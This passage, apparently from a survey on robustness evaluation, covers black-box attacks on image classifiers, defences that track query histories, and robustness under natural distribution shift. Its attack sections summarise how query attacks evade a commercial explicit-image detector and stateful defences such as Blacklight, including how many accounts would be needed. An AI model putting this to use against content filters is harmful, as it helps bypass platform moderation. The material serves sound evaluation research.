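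| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

An evaluator who ran only HopSkipJump would have concluded that the network resisted three-quarters of hard-label attacks, when three other methods succeeded almost every time. Suya and colleagues note that attacks that estimate gradients are better at finding the smallest change, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better within a fixed budget, especially when the budget limits how much each pixel can change. HopSkipJump estimates gradients, so its low score is partly due to being tested within a fixed budget.

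DPAttack's advantage is largest at low query limits because it chooses its starting direction from the frequencies present in the image, before sending any query. One of its settings still has to suit the target, and the version in the table uses about 15 queries per image to choose it, so that version never succeeds with a limit of 10. A version with the setting fixed in advance succeeds on 37.0% of images at that limit. But Liu and colleagues fixed it at the value with the best average results, and a real attacker would presumably need queries to find that value.

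Targeted attacks are harder when the model returns scores for only its few most likely classes, because the attacker's chosen class is rarely among them at the start. Attacks designed for this setting begin with an image of the chosen class and move it towards the original image while keeping the chosen class in the list. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in this way and tested it with up to 100,000 queries, each of which returned only the top class and its score. The adapted attack clearly beat a version of NES, the previous best attack for this setting. SignFlip, a hard-label attack that doesn't use the score, beat the adapted Square Attack at most query counts.

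An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use any hard-label attack. If Suya and colleagues had compared only the two attacks built for this kind of feedback, they would have reported an advance that an attacker could surpass by ignoring the scores. The baselines for a new attack should therefore include the best attacks that use less information.

### When the attacker also has surrogates

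Baselines must also get any extra resources that the new attack uses. ODS-RGF estimates the target's gradient along directions taken from the gradients of surrogate models. In its original evaluation, it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a hybrid of existing attacks. The hybrid first makes adversarial examples on the same four surrogates that ODS-RGF uses and tries them on the target. It then runs Square Attack only on the images for which this transfer attack fails.

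| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The hybrid needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and succeeded slightly more often. It saved queries because transfer alone worked on about 95% of images, according to a rough calculation. This assumes that each transferred example takes one query and each failure takes another 2,317, which gives the average of 117.

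The original comparison gave ODS-RGF four surrogates and the baseline none, so it showed that access to surrogates reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, but not that ODS-RGF uses them well. Once both attackers had the same resources, the claimed advance disappeared. Papers can avoid this confusion by reporting separate versions of an attack with and without surrogates, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) does.

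### What a query costs

The first hard-label attack, Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and most papers still rank attacks by total queries. This is the right measure if the attacker pays a fixed fee per query. It can mislead for a system that filters out harmful content, because the operator may punish users whose uploads it catches. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the model puts it in the class that the attacker is trying to escape. They write the attacker's cost as

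$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. On ImageNet, they counted each query that kept the original label as flagged. The table shows the median number of queries that attacks on ResNet-50 needed to reach a given size of change.

| Attack | Size of change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
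|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean length of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean length of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 for each value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | 8/255 for each value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones. Suppose they want to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the original input and a misclassified one. Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 10 queries, of which about half get flagged. Moving in tiny steps from the misclassified input towards the original produces only one flagged query, the last, but may take 1,000 queries. A coarse pass followed by a fine one produces two flagged queries and takes at most about 63 in total.

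Debenedetti and colleagues built this kind of search into RayS and tested it on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach a typical change of 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The modified attack needed 311 queries, 79 of which were flagged. The modified attack is therefore better for the attacker if being flagged is at least about as bad as having to make one more query. Facebook's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under such a rule, ordinary RayS would need about 25 accounts and the modified version about 12.

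For attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, the stealthiest versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. They make sense only if a flagged query is roughly a thousand times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one. Debenedetti and colleagues think the ratio may be that high on social media, since users can upload thousands of acceptable pictures but only a few forbidden ones.

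Seeing the model's scores, rather than only its decisions, does not make an attacker harder to detect. Attacks that use scores typically start from the original, forbidden input, so almost all their queries get flagged until one succeeds. Few security filters are likely to return scores, but an evaluator who assumes that one does should count flagged queries as well as total queries.

The input format also makes attacks harder. Real services accept images whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many attacks measure distances in much finer steps. Debenedetti and colleagues had to make RayS coarser before it would work on the commercial detector, and they suspect this is why the attack needed larger changes there than on the other models. The 32/255 changes were noticeable but didn't hide what the images showed.

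### Defences that watch the query history

Most query attacks send many similar inputs, a pattern the defender can look for. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a record of each account's queries. A neural network converts each query into a vector, and the system bans the account if a new query's vector is too close to its nearest neighbours in the record. Such defences are called stateful because their response depends on earlier queries.

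An attacker with several accounts can evade a defence that keeps a separate record of queries for each one. Feng and colleagues completed standard attacks on this defence with fewer than 25 accounts, and Square Attack needed only two on average. Blacklight, a later defence, keeps one record for all accounts. It turns segments of each image into short codes and rejects any query that shares too many codes with an earlier one. In its developers' tests, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker rotated or shifted each query to disguise it.

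Those attacks disguised their queries without using feedback from the defence. Feng and colleagues observed that an attacker can infer from a rejection that two queries were too similar. They modified six existing attacks to use this feedback when choosing how far apart to place their queries. An attacker could use the modified attacks without knowing which defence was running, or whether there was one. Against Blacklight and three other stateful defences, the success rate of the best attacks rose from close to 0% to almost 100%. The extra queries would have cost between \$1 and \$18 at the prices of online services.

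These results resemble the white-box cases in which developers tested a defence only against attacks that ignored it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the usual threat model is too generous because it lets an attacker send a model a large number of queries unnoticed. It reports that Blacklight and two simpler detectors were effective at recognising attacks, including Square Attack. The objection is reasonable, but given Feng and colleagues' results, detecting an attack that takes no account of the detector is weak evidence of security. More recently, Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of DPAttack's queries.

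A defender could respond by rejecting queries even when they are less alike, but this also rejects more honest users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, which sends a long series of nearly identical pictures. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences and show how it trades off against false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attacks to comparing queries one pair at a time. In Feng and colleagues' tests, attacks adjusted to the stricter threshold and still succeeded at a high rate.

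Another approach is to look for queries near the decision boundary, where the model gives its top two classes almost equal probability, and flag accounts that send many of them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* points out that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably already close to success. Query histories also cannot reveal a pure transfer attack, so Chen and colleagues proposed combining their detector with a separate defence against transfer.

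### What to report

A paper should plot the success rate against the number of queries, since the best attack at 50 queries may not be the best at 5,000. The count should include queries spent on choosing settings and queries that the system rejected. An average query count can't replace the plot, because papers usually compute it over successful attacks only. For example, in attacks on the ImageNet network Inception-v3 with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many difficult images on which SimBA failed. On images where both of them and a third attack succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

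Researchers should report exactly what feedback the attacker receives, including how many classes have scores and whether the attacker can see that the system rejected a query. If the system detects or punishes suspicious behaviour, they should also give the rule, the number of flagged queries and the number of accounts the attacker may use. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each. For a stateful defence, researchers should also report the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic that contains near-duplicates. They should keep the defence on throughout the attack, as Feng and colleagues did in their experiments.

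Suya and colleagues also consider the attacker's computing time. They compared RayS with BayesOpt, a hard-label attack that builds a statistical model of the target to choose each query. BayesOpt had the higher success rate at low query counts, but RayS did far better when both attacks had the same running time. An attacker who holds the model in a locked device, where queries are free, would choose RayS. When the target returned full scores, Square Attack beat the corresponding version of BayesOpt on both measures.

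*RobustBlack* (2024) tested leading black-box attacks, both transfer and query-based, on defended ImageNet models and found that simple adversarial training stopped most of them. An attack that has succeeded only against undefended networks is therefore a poor test of a new defence.

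## Evaluation under natural distribution shift

When data change without an attacker, the evaluator only has to run the model on a sample of the new data and count the errors. The count is hard to interpret, since a model may do well on new data just because it is a better classifier in general.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare two hypothetical models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on a standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points while A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust, and they propose a protocol that measures robustness separately from accuracy.

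### Effective and relative robustness

The protocol needs two test sets with compatible classes. ObjectNet, for example, shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so the evaluator measures standard accuracy only on ImageNet pictures from those classes. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy might only mean that some classes are harder than others.

People must also check the labels in both test sets. If 5% of the labels in the shifted set were wrong, even a perfect classifier would seem to lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy.

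Next, the evaluator measures both accuracies for many ordinary models. These are models that developers trained only on the standard training set, without any technique meant to improve robustness. To fit a curve to the results, the evaluator first converts each accuracy $a$ to the logit scale:

$$\mathrm{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

This scale gives more weight to gains near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors and adds 0.70 to the logit, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. On the logit scale, the results for ordinary models lie close to a straight line,

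$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x))=m\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+c.$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy $x$, and $m$ and $c$ are the slope and intercept of the fit. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ are the standard and shifted accuracies of a model $f$, its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

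An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero. A positive value means the model does better on the shifted data than its standard accuracy predicts.

Relative robustness measures what a technique does to a particular model. If $f'$ is the version of $f$ trained with the technique, then

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Suppose that $m=1$ and $c=-\ln 2$. The shift then halves an ordinary model's odds of a correct answer. If its standard accuracy is 80%, its odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is an accuracy of 66.7%. If its standard accuracy is 90%, its odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which is an accuracy of 81.8%. Relative to this curve, model A has an effective robustness of 8.3 points and model B of −5.8 points.

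The table applies the same curve to an ordinary model and two techniques that change it.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Curve's prediction | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | – |
| With technique P | 75% | 64% | 60% | +4 | −2.7 |
| With technique Q | 90% | 78% | 81.8% | −3.8 | +11.3 |

Technique P lowers the model's standard accuracy. The resulting model is more robust than others with the same standard accuracy, but it makes more errors on the shifted data than the original did, so the original is the better choice for that data. Technique Q improves accuracy on both test sets, but an ordinary model with 90% standard accuracy would do even better on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues consider a technique useful only if both measures are positive.

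Other papers use "effective robustness" for different quantities. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines it as the gap between standard and shifted accuracy, and *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy. In the invented example, ordinary models with standard accuracies of 80% and 90% both have an effective robustness of zero under the formula above. Their ratios are 0.83 and 0.91, so the more accurate model scores higher on the ratio just because it is more accurate. A paper that reports effective robustness should therefore give its formula.

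### Results from 2020

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, most of them synthetic. The natural conditions included four dataset shifts, for which researchers collected new images in a different way from the originals. The best known is ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating the process that had produced the ImageNet test set. People classify the images in both sets about equally well, but every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2.

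Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The line fitted to the 78 ordinary models had an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding. The fit for ObjectNet was almost as good, at 0.95. Because the points lie so close to the line, even a small departure is visible.

Few models departed far from it. The testbed included 86 models whose developers had used robustness techniques, such as adversarial training or special changes to the training images. These techniques gave little or no benefit on the dataset shifts. Extra training data sometimes helped, as the table shows for four of the models.

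| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7% | +1.6 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images held by Google | 88.3% | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.2 points |

For EfficientNet-L2, the baseline curve predicted a drop of 8.6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, and the actual drop was 7.5. This small gain of 1.1 points depends on extending the curve, because EfficientNet-L2 is more accurate on ImageNet than the best ordinary model in the testbed, which reached 84.7%. The curve must be extended in the same way for any new model that is more accurate than every model used to fit it.

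The amount of data did not explain the gains. Two models in the table used the same 300 million images but had different results. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet training set. These networks were less accurate on both test sets, but their accuracies still fell on the line.

### Why the baseline is an ordinary model

When a model is tested on naturally shifted data, the main worry is that a gain will be attributed to a robustness technique when it comes from a larger network or better tuning. The right comparison is therefore with an ordinary model that has the same standard accuracy and was tuned as carefully. The test involves no search for adversarial inputs, so a weak search cannot distort the result. Attacking the shifted photographs would not help, because it would measure errors under the worst small change to each photograph rather than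 the error rate on the photographs as they are.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image changes whose strength increases gradually, shows why it matters to compare models at equal standard accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy under these changes, but they also had higher standard accuracy. Once the analysis controlled for standard accuracy, the number of parameters explained none of the improvement in robustness.

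Careful tuning also matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested methods that learn from several domains, or sources of data, and aim to work on a new one. One of their datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They held out each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the held-out one. Their testbed, DomainBed, covered seven datasets and compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data.

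Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training did better than all the results they found in earlier papers. On PACS it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with a previous best of 84.5%. They suspect the improvement came from a larger network, stronger random changes to the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They then gave all nine methods the same advantages, and no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

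They also found that results depend on how researchers choose a model's settings. Someone preparing a model for an unseen target domain has no examples from it, so they have to choose settings using the training domains. Some researchers nevertheless use data from the target domain. The table compares the two approaches for ordinary training, CORAL and IRM (invariant risk minimisation). CORAL makes the network's internal features statistically similar across domains, while IRM looks for features that allow the same classifier to work best in every domain. Coloured MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to another.

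| Method | Coloured MNIST, tuned on training domains | Coloured MNIST, tuned on target domain | Average of 7 datasets, tuned on training domains | Average of 7 datasets, tuned on target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |

On Coloured MNIST, IRM appears to beat ordinary training by nearly 12 points if both use target data for tuning, but the advantage disappears if neither does. Comparing IRM tuned on target data with ordinary training tuned only on the training domains would exaggerate the gain further, to 18 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

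*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), however, found cases with medical data in which specialised methods did better than ordinary training. The gains were significant only when the researchers built an extremely strong misleading pattern into the training data and reversed it in the test data. In those cases, ordinary training did worse than chance, but the specialised methods also performed poorly.

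### Shifts between hospitals, regions and times

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur when people use machine learning in practice, unlike the shift from photographs to cartoons, which few people need a classifier to handle. In Camelyon17, a model learns to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and is tested on images from another. In FMoW, a model learns to identify buildings and land use in satellite images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 or later. The score for FMoW is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.

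The table shows Koh and colleagues' results for ordinary training on four of the datasets. The comparison score is their estimate of how well a model performs without the shift.

| Dataset | Task | Shifted score | Comparison score | Result under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| FMoW | Identify land use | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
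| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |

The comparison score must be chosen carefully because the new data may be harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count. A model trained on European images might therefore do badly on North American fields even if training on North American images would not help. Koh and colleagues recommend holding the test data fixed and changing the training data. For FMoW, they trained a second model on a mixture that included some of the later images and tested both models on the same kind of images. The 16-point gap therefore comes from the shift rather than from harder images.

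The two Camelyon17 results come from different test images, so the 23-point gap could partly reflect a difference in difficulty. Later results make this unlikely to be the main cause. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023), every model was pretrained on other images before training on Camelyon17, and all of them could exceed 90% on its test set. The 70.3% figure is therefore a historical baseline, and beating it does not necessarily improve on current practice.

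Koh and colleagues also tried CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss. On most of the datasets, none of them improved on ordinary training. The exception was CivilComments, where Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Every group in that dataset appears in the training data, so a method can help by giving the rare ones more weight, which isn't possible for a hospital that is missing from the training data.

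WILDS can't show how often real shifts cause large drops in performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where such drops occur. They examined other datasets, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places, and left them out because accuracy hardly fell.

### Models trained on data from the web

The protocol assumes that the evaluator knows which data are new to the model. This was reasonable when most image classifiers were trained on ImageNet alone, but it is much less so for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

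OpenAI's CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* reports that CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 both have 76% accuracy on ImageNet, but that CLIP is 6 points more accurate on ImageNetV2 and 35 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Because the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, the curve predicts the same accuracy for both under shift, so these gaps are also differences in effective robustness. Extra data had previously brought gains of only one or two points on ImageNetV2.

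CLIP's robustness could come from its training data or its use of language, since it differs from an ordinary classifier in both. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these explanations by training CLIP-style models on ImageNet pictures with their original captions. On most shifts, the relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift was roughly the same for these models as for classifiers trained on the same pictures without captions, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. CLIP's robustness therefore seems to come more from its training data than from its use of language.

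The source of the data matters too. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections of images and captions. All six gave the same line on ImageNetV2, but stock photos from Shutterstock worked best for sketches, and images from RedCaps worked best for ObjectNet. Adding more images from one source may have little effect. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), increasing the number of training images from 10 million to 100 million did not significantly move the line for ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-Sketch.

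One explanation for these patterns is that the training data already contain the "shifted" images or similar ones. Taori and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020 for models trained on Instagram pictures. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) argues that CLIP's developers did not check for overlap rigorously enough and proposes removing test images that match or closely resemble training images.

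Removing near-copies doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that has seen millions of other sketches is still familiar with sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls this domain contamination. It reports that after earlier researchers had removed images very similar to the test sets from a web dataset, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

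To measure the effect, they labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They used the classifiers to build a training set of 57 million photographs, then trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on others of the same size. They also removed photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

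| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The last row is the clearest evidence, because the random sample also contained many ambiguous images that the set of photographs lacked. The loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist with larger sets, which they did not test.

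On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and another test set of photographs, CLIP had the same effective robustness whether or not its training data included renditions. Domain contamination therefore explains much of CLIP's success with sketches, but not its advantage on unfamiliar photographs.

Knowing why a model classifies sketches well helps predict how it will handle images unlike any in its training data, though this may not matter to a user who only wants to sort sketches. If the model has already seen many sketches, a high score on ImageNet-Sketch is weak evidence of how it will handle such unfamiliar images. This problem affects older benchmarks more generally. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that the usual domain generalisation tests are too easy for models of CLIP's size, possibly because of contamination. It instead trains CLIP further on ImageNet and tests it on a wider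 range of images and classes.

### When the linear relation fails

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gave the linear relation between standard accuracy and accuracy on shifted data its usual name. Recent work shows that, for part of the data, improving standard accuracy can fail badly as a way to improve accuracy under shift, although the relation seems to suggest that it is enough.

The relation between standard and shifted accuracy should fail when models rely on misleading patterns. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of training pictures in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model that uses the background to identify the animal will do well on similar pictures, but worse than other models on pictures of cows in a desert. Across many such models, those with higher standard accuracy could then have lower shifted accuracy.

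In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern inside existing test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. They then used an algorithm called OODSelect to choose a subset of a given size on which standard and shifted accuracy had the lowest possible correlation. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

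| Dataset | Shift | Size of subset | Share of shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | New hospital system | 55,000 | About 75% |
| CivilComments | Demographic groups | 25,000 | About 50% |
| Terra Incognita | New wildlife camera | 1,500 | About 25% |
| PACS | Sketches | 250 | About 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole shifted test set and −0.60 in the subset, which contained a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. An evaluator who looked only at the overall result would choose the model with the highest standard accuracy, but that model would tend to do worse than others on most of the new patients.

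OODSelect searches for failures, as an attack does, but it selects existing examples instead of altering them. Because such a search could find a meaningless pattern by chance, Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The negative correlation for X-rays remained when the two groups had entirely different architectures, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation in the selected images.

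They did not find the same failure in models trained on images and text from the web. For these models, standard accuracy and accuracy on the selected subsets still rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This is not good evidence of robustness, because the models may have trained on both test sets, or on neither, in which case the standard test set would be as unfamiliar as the shifted one.

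In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on misleading patterns, and show that the positive linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears under these conditions. Most leading datasets still show the relation, so they are poor tests of this kind of failure. DomainBed's finding that ordinary training matches specialised methods may therefore be partly due to the datasets it used.

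A language model that does better than expected on one shifted test set may not do so on others, so robustness may not be one general property. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested this by removing the part of each score that ordinary accuracy predicts and then correlating what remained. For the language model OLMo 2, on tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, there was no clear pattern. Results could be strongly correlated on one pair of test sets and negatively correlated on another. A claim of robustness based on a single shifted test set should therefore cover only that shift.

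### What to report

A paper should state how the shift arose and whether the test data could have been in the training set. For a model trained on web data, it should describe the pretraining data and any search of that data for near-copies of the test images or similar kinds of image. If the developer does not disclose the data, outsiders can still report the model's accuracy, but they can't establish that the test set was new to the model. A fair comparison between two training techniques should use the same pretraining data for both.

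The paper should also say whether anyone used target data to train the model or choose its settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied this practice, they allowed each method 20 checks against target data and labelled the results separately. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose settings using a separate set of shifted data, such as photographs from cameras that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. This lets developers choose settings that suit shifted data without tuning on the test set.

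Researchers who report effective robustness should state which models they fitted the curve to, which scale they used, and whether the new model's accuracy lies within the range of those models. They should also report the two raw accuracies so that others can recalculate the result with a different baseline.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake news detectors across subjects such as health and politics. Two detectors have almost the same average accuracy on one dataset, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracies on their worst subjects are 86.96% and 89.66%. Another detector averages 88.65%, with 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science.

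Results for the worst group are also more affected by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten groups, and the test has 100 examples per group. The lowest of the ten measured accuracies will typically be about 85% by chance alone. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before the test where they can, and report each group's size and a confidence interval for its accuracy.

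Even a large test set can make an accuracy estimate look more precise than it is. The shifted test set in Camelyon17 has 85,054 small images. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 70.3% would be only about 0.3 points either way. But *Accuracy on the Line* explains that all the images come from 10 slides at a single hospital. When Koh and colleagues repeated the training with different random choices, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Neither figure includes the variation between hospitals, which an evaluator can estimate only by testing at several of them.

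## Whether robustness to attacks predicts robustness to natural shift

Image classifiers that resist attacks mostly don't do well on naturally shifted data, so attacks are a poor substitute for testing on natural shift, even though they are more convenient. Testing on natural shift requires new data with labels that people have checked, whereas PGD needs only the model and its original test set.

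### Correlations across ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues looked for a relationship between robustness to natural shift and robustness to synthetic change among the models in their testbed that used robustness techniques or extra training data. They calculated each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy beyond what its standard accuracy predicts. They did this on ImageNetV2 and under two kinds of synthetic change: a wide range of image corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, and four PGD attacks with small perturbation budgets.

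Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness between models (the square of 0.24), and robustness to attacks for almost none. On ObjectNet, the correlation was −0.01 for corruptions and −0.26 for attacks.

For example, ShuffleNet, a small ordinary network, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 both have an ImageNet accuracy of about 60.5%. Under the four attacks, the ResNet-50's average accuracy was about 57% and ShuffleNet's was about 16%. On ImageNetV2, both were within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy predicted by the curve for ordinary models.

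Most models have an effective robustness near zero on ImageNetV2, so any measure has little variation to predict. Averaging over many corruptions can also hide a stronger relationship with one of them. For example, robustness to changes in brightness had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points, so developers can't rely on this correlation to improve a model.

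### Consecutive video frames

Adversarial training did help on two tests made from videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. These tests measure standard accuracy on one chosen frame per clip. For shifted accuracy, the model fails a clip if it mislabels any of up to 20 neighbouring frames that people see as similar to the chosen one.

Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, respectively, so they usually did worse on the shifted frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

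Both results can be true because adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy. In the notation of the previous section, a model's shifted accuracy is the curve's prediction $\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$ plus its effective robustness $\rho$. For an ordinary model $f$ and its adversarially trained version $f'$, relative robustness is therefore

$$\tau(f')=\rho(f')-\rho(f)-\big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))\big].$$

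The term in square brackets is the loss of shifted accuracy that the curve predicts from the loss of standard accuracy. For the ResNet-50 versions alone, effective robustness averaged 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the curve, the predicted loss is $4.3+8.5=12.8$ points. Adversarial training recovered 4.3 of those points by making predictions more stable between frames, leaving a net loss of 8.5. On YTBB-Robust, the same calculation gives a predicted loss of 4.6 points and a gain of 3.9.

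Robustness to attacks predicted effective robustness well here, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.70. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly and the score depends on the worst of them. The test is therefore much closer to an attack within a small perturbation budget than ImageNetV2 is, although nobody altered the frames.

### The case for a connection

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that research on attacks and research on corrupted images address essentially the same problem. Their argument starts with a linear classifier and an image to which someone adds random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. If the classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

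$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\mu$. For an error rate of 1% it is about −2.33, so that error rate under noise with $\sigma=0.1$ implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.54$ away, more than 20 times as far. Occasional errors in heavy noise therefore imply that a much smaller worst-case change would also cause an error.

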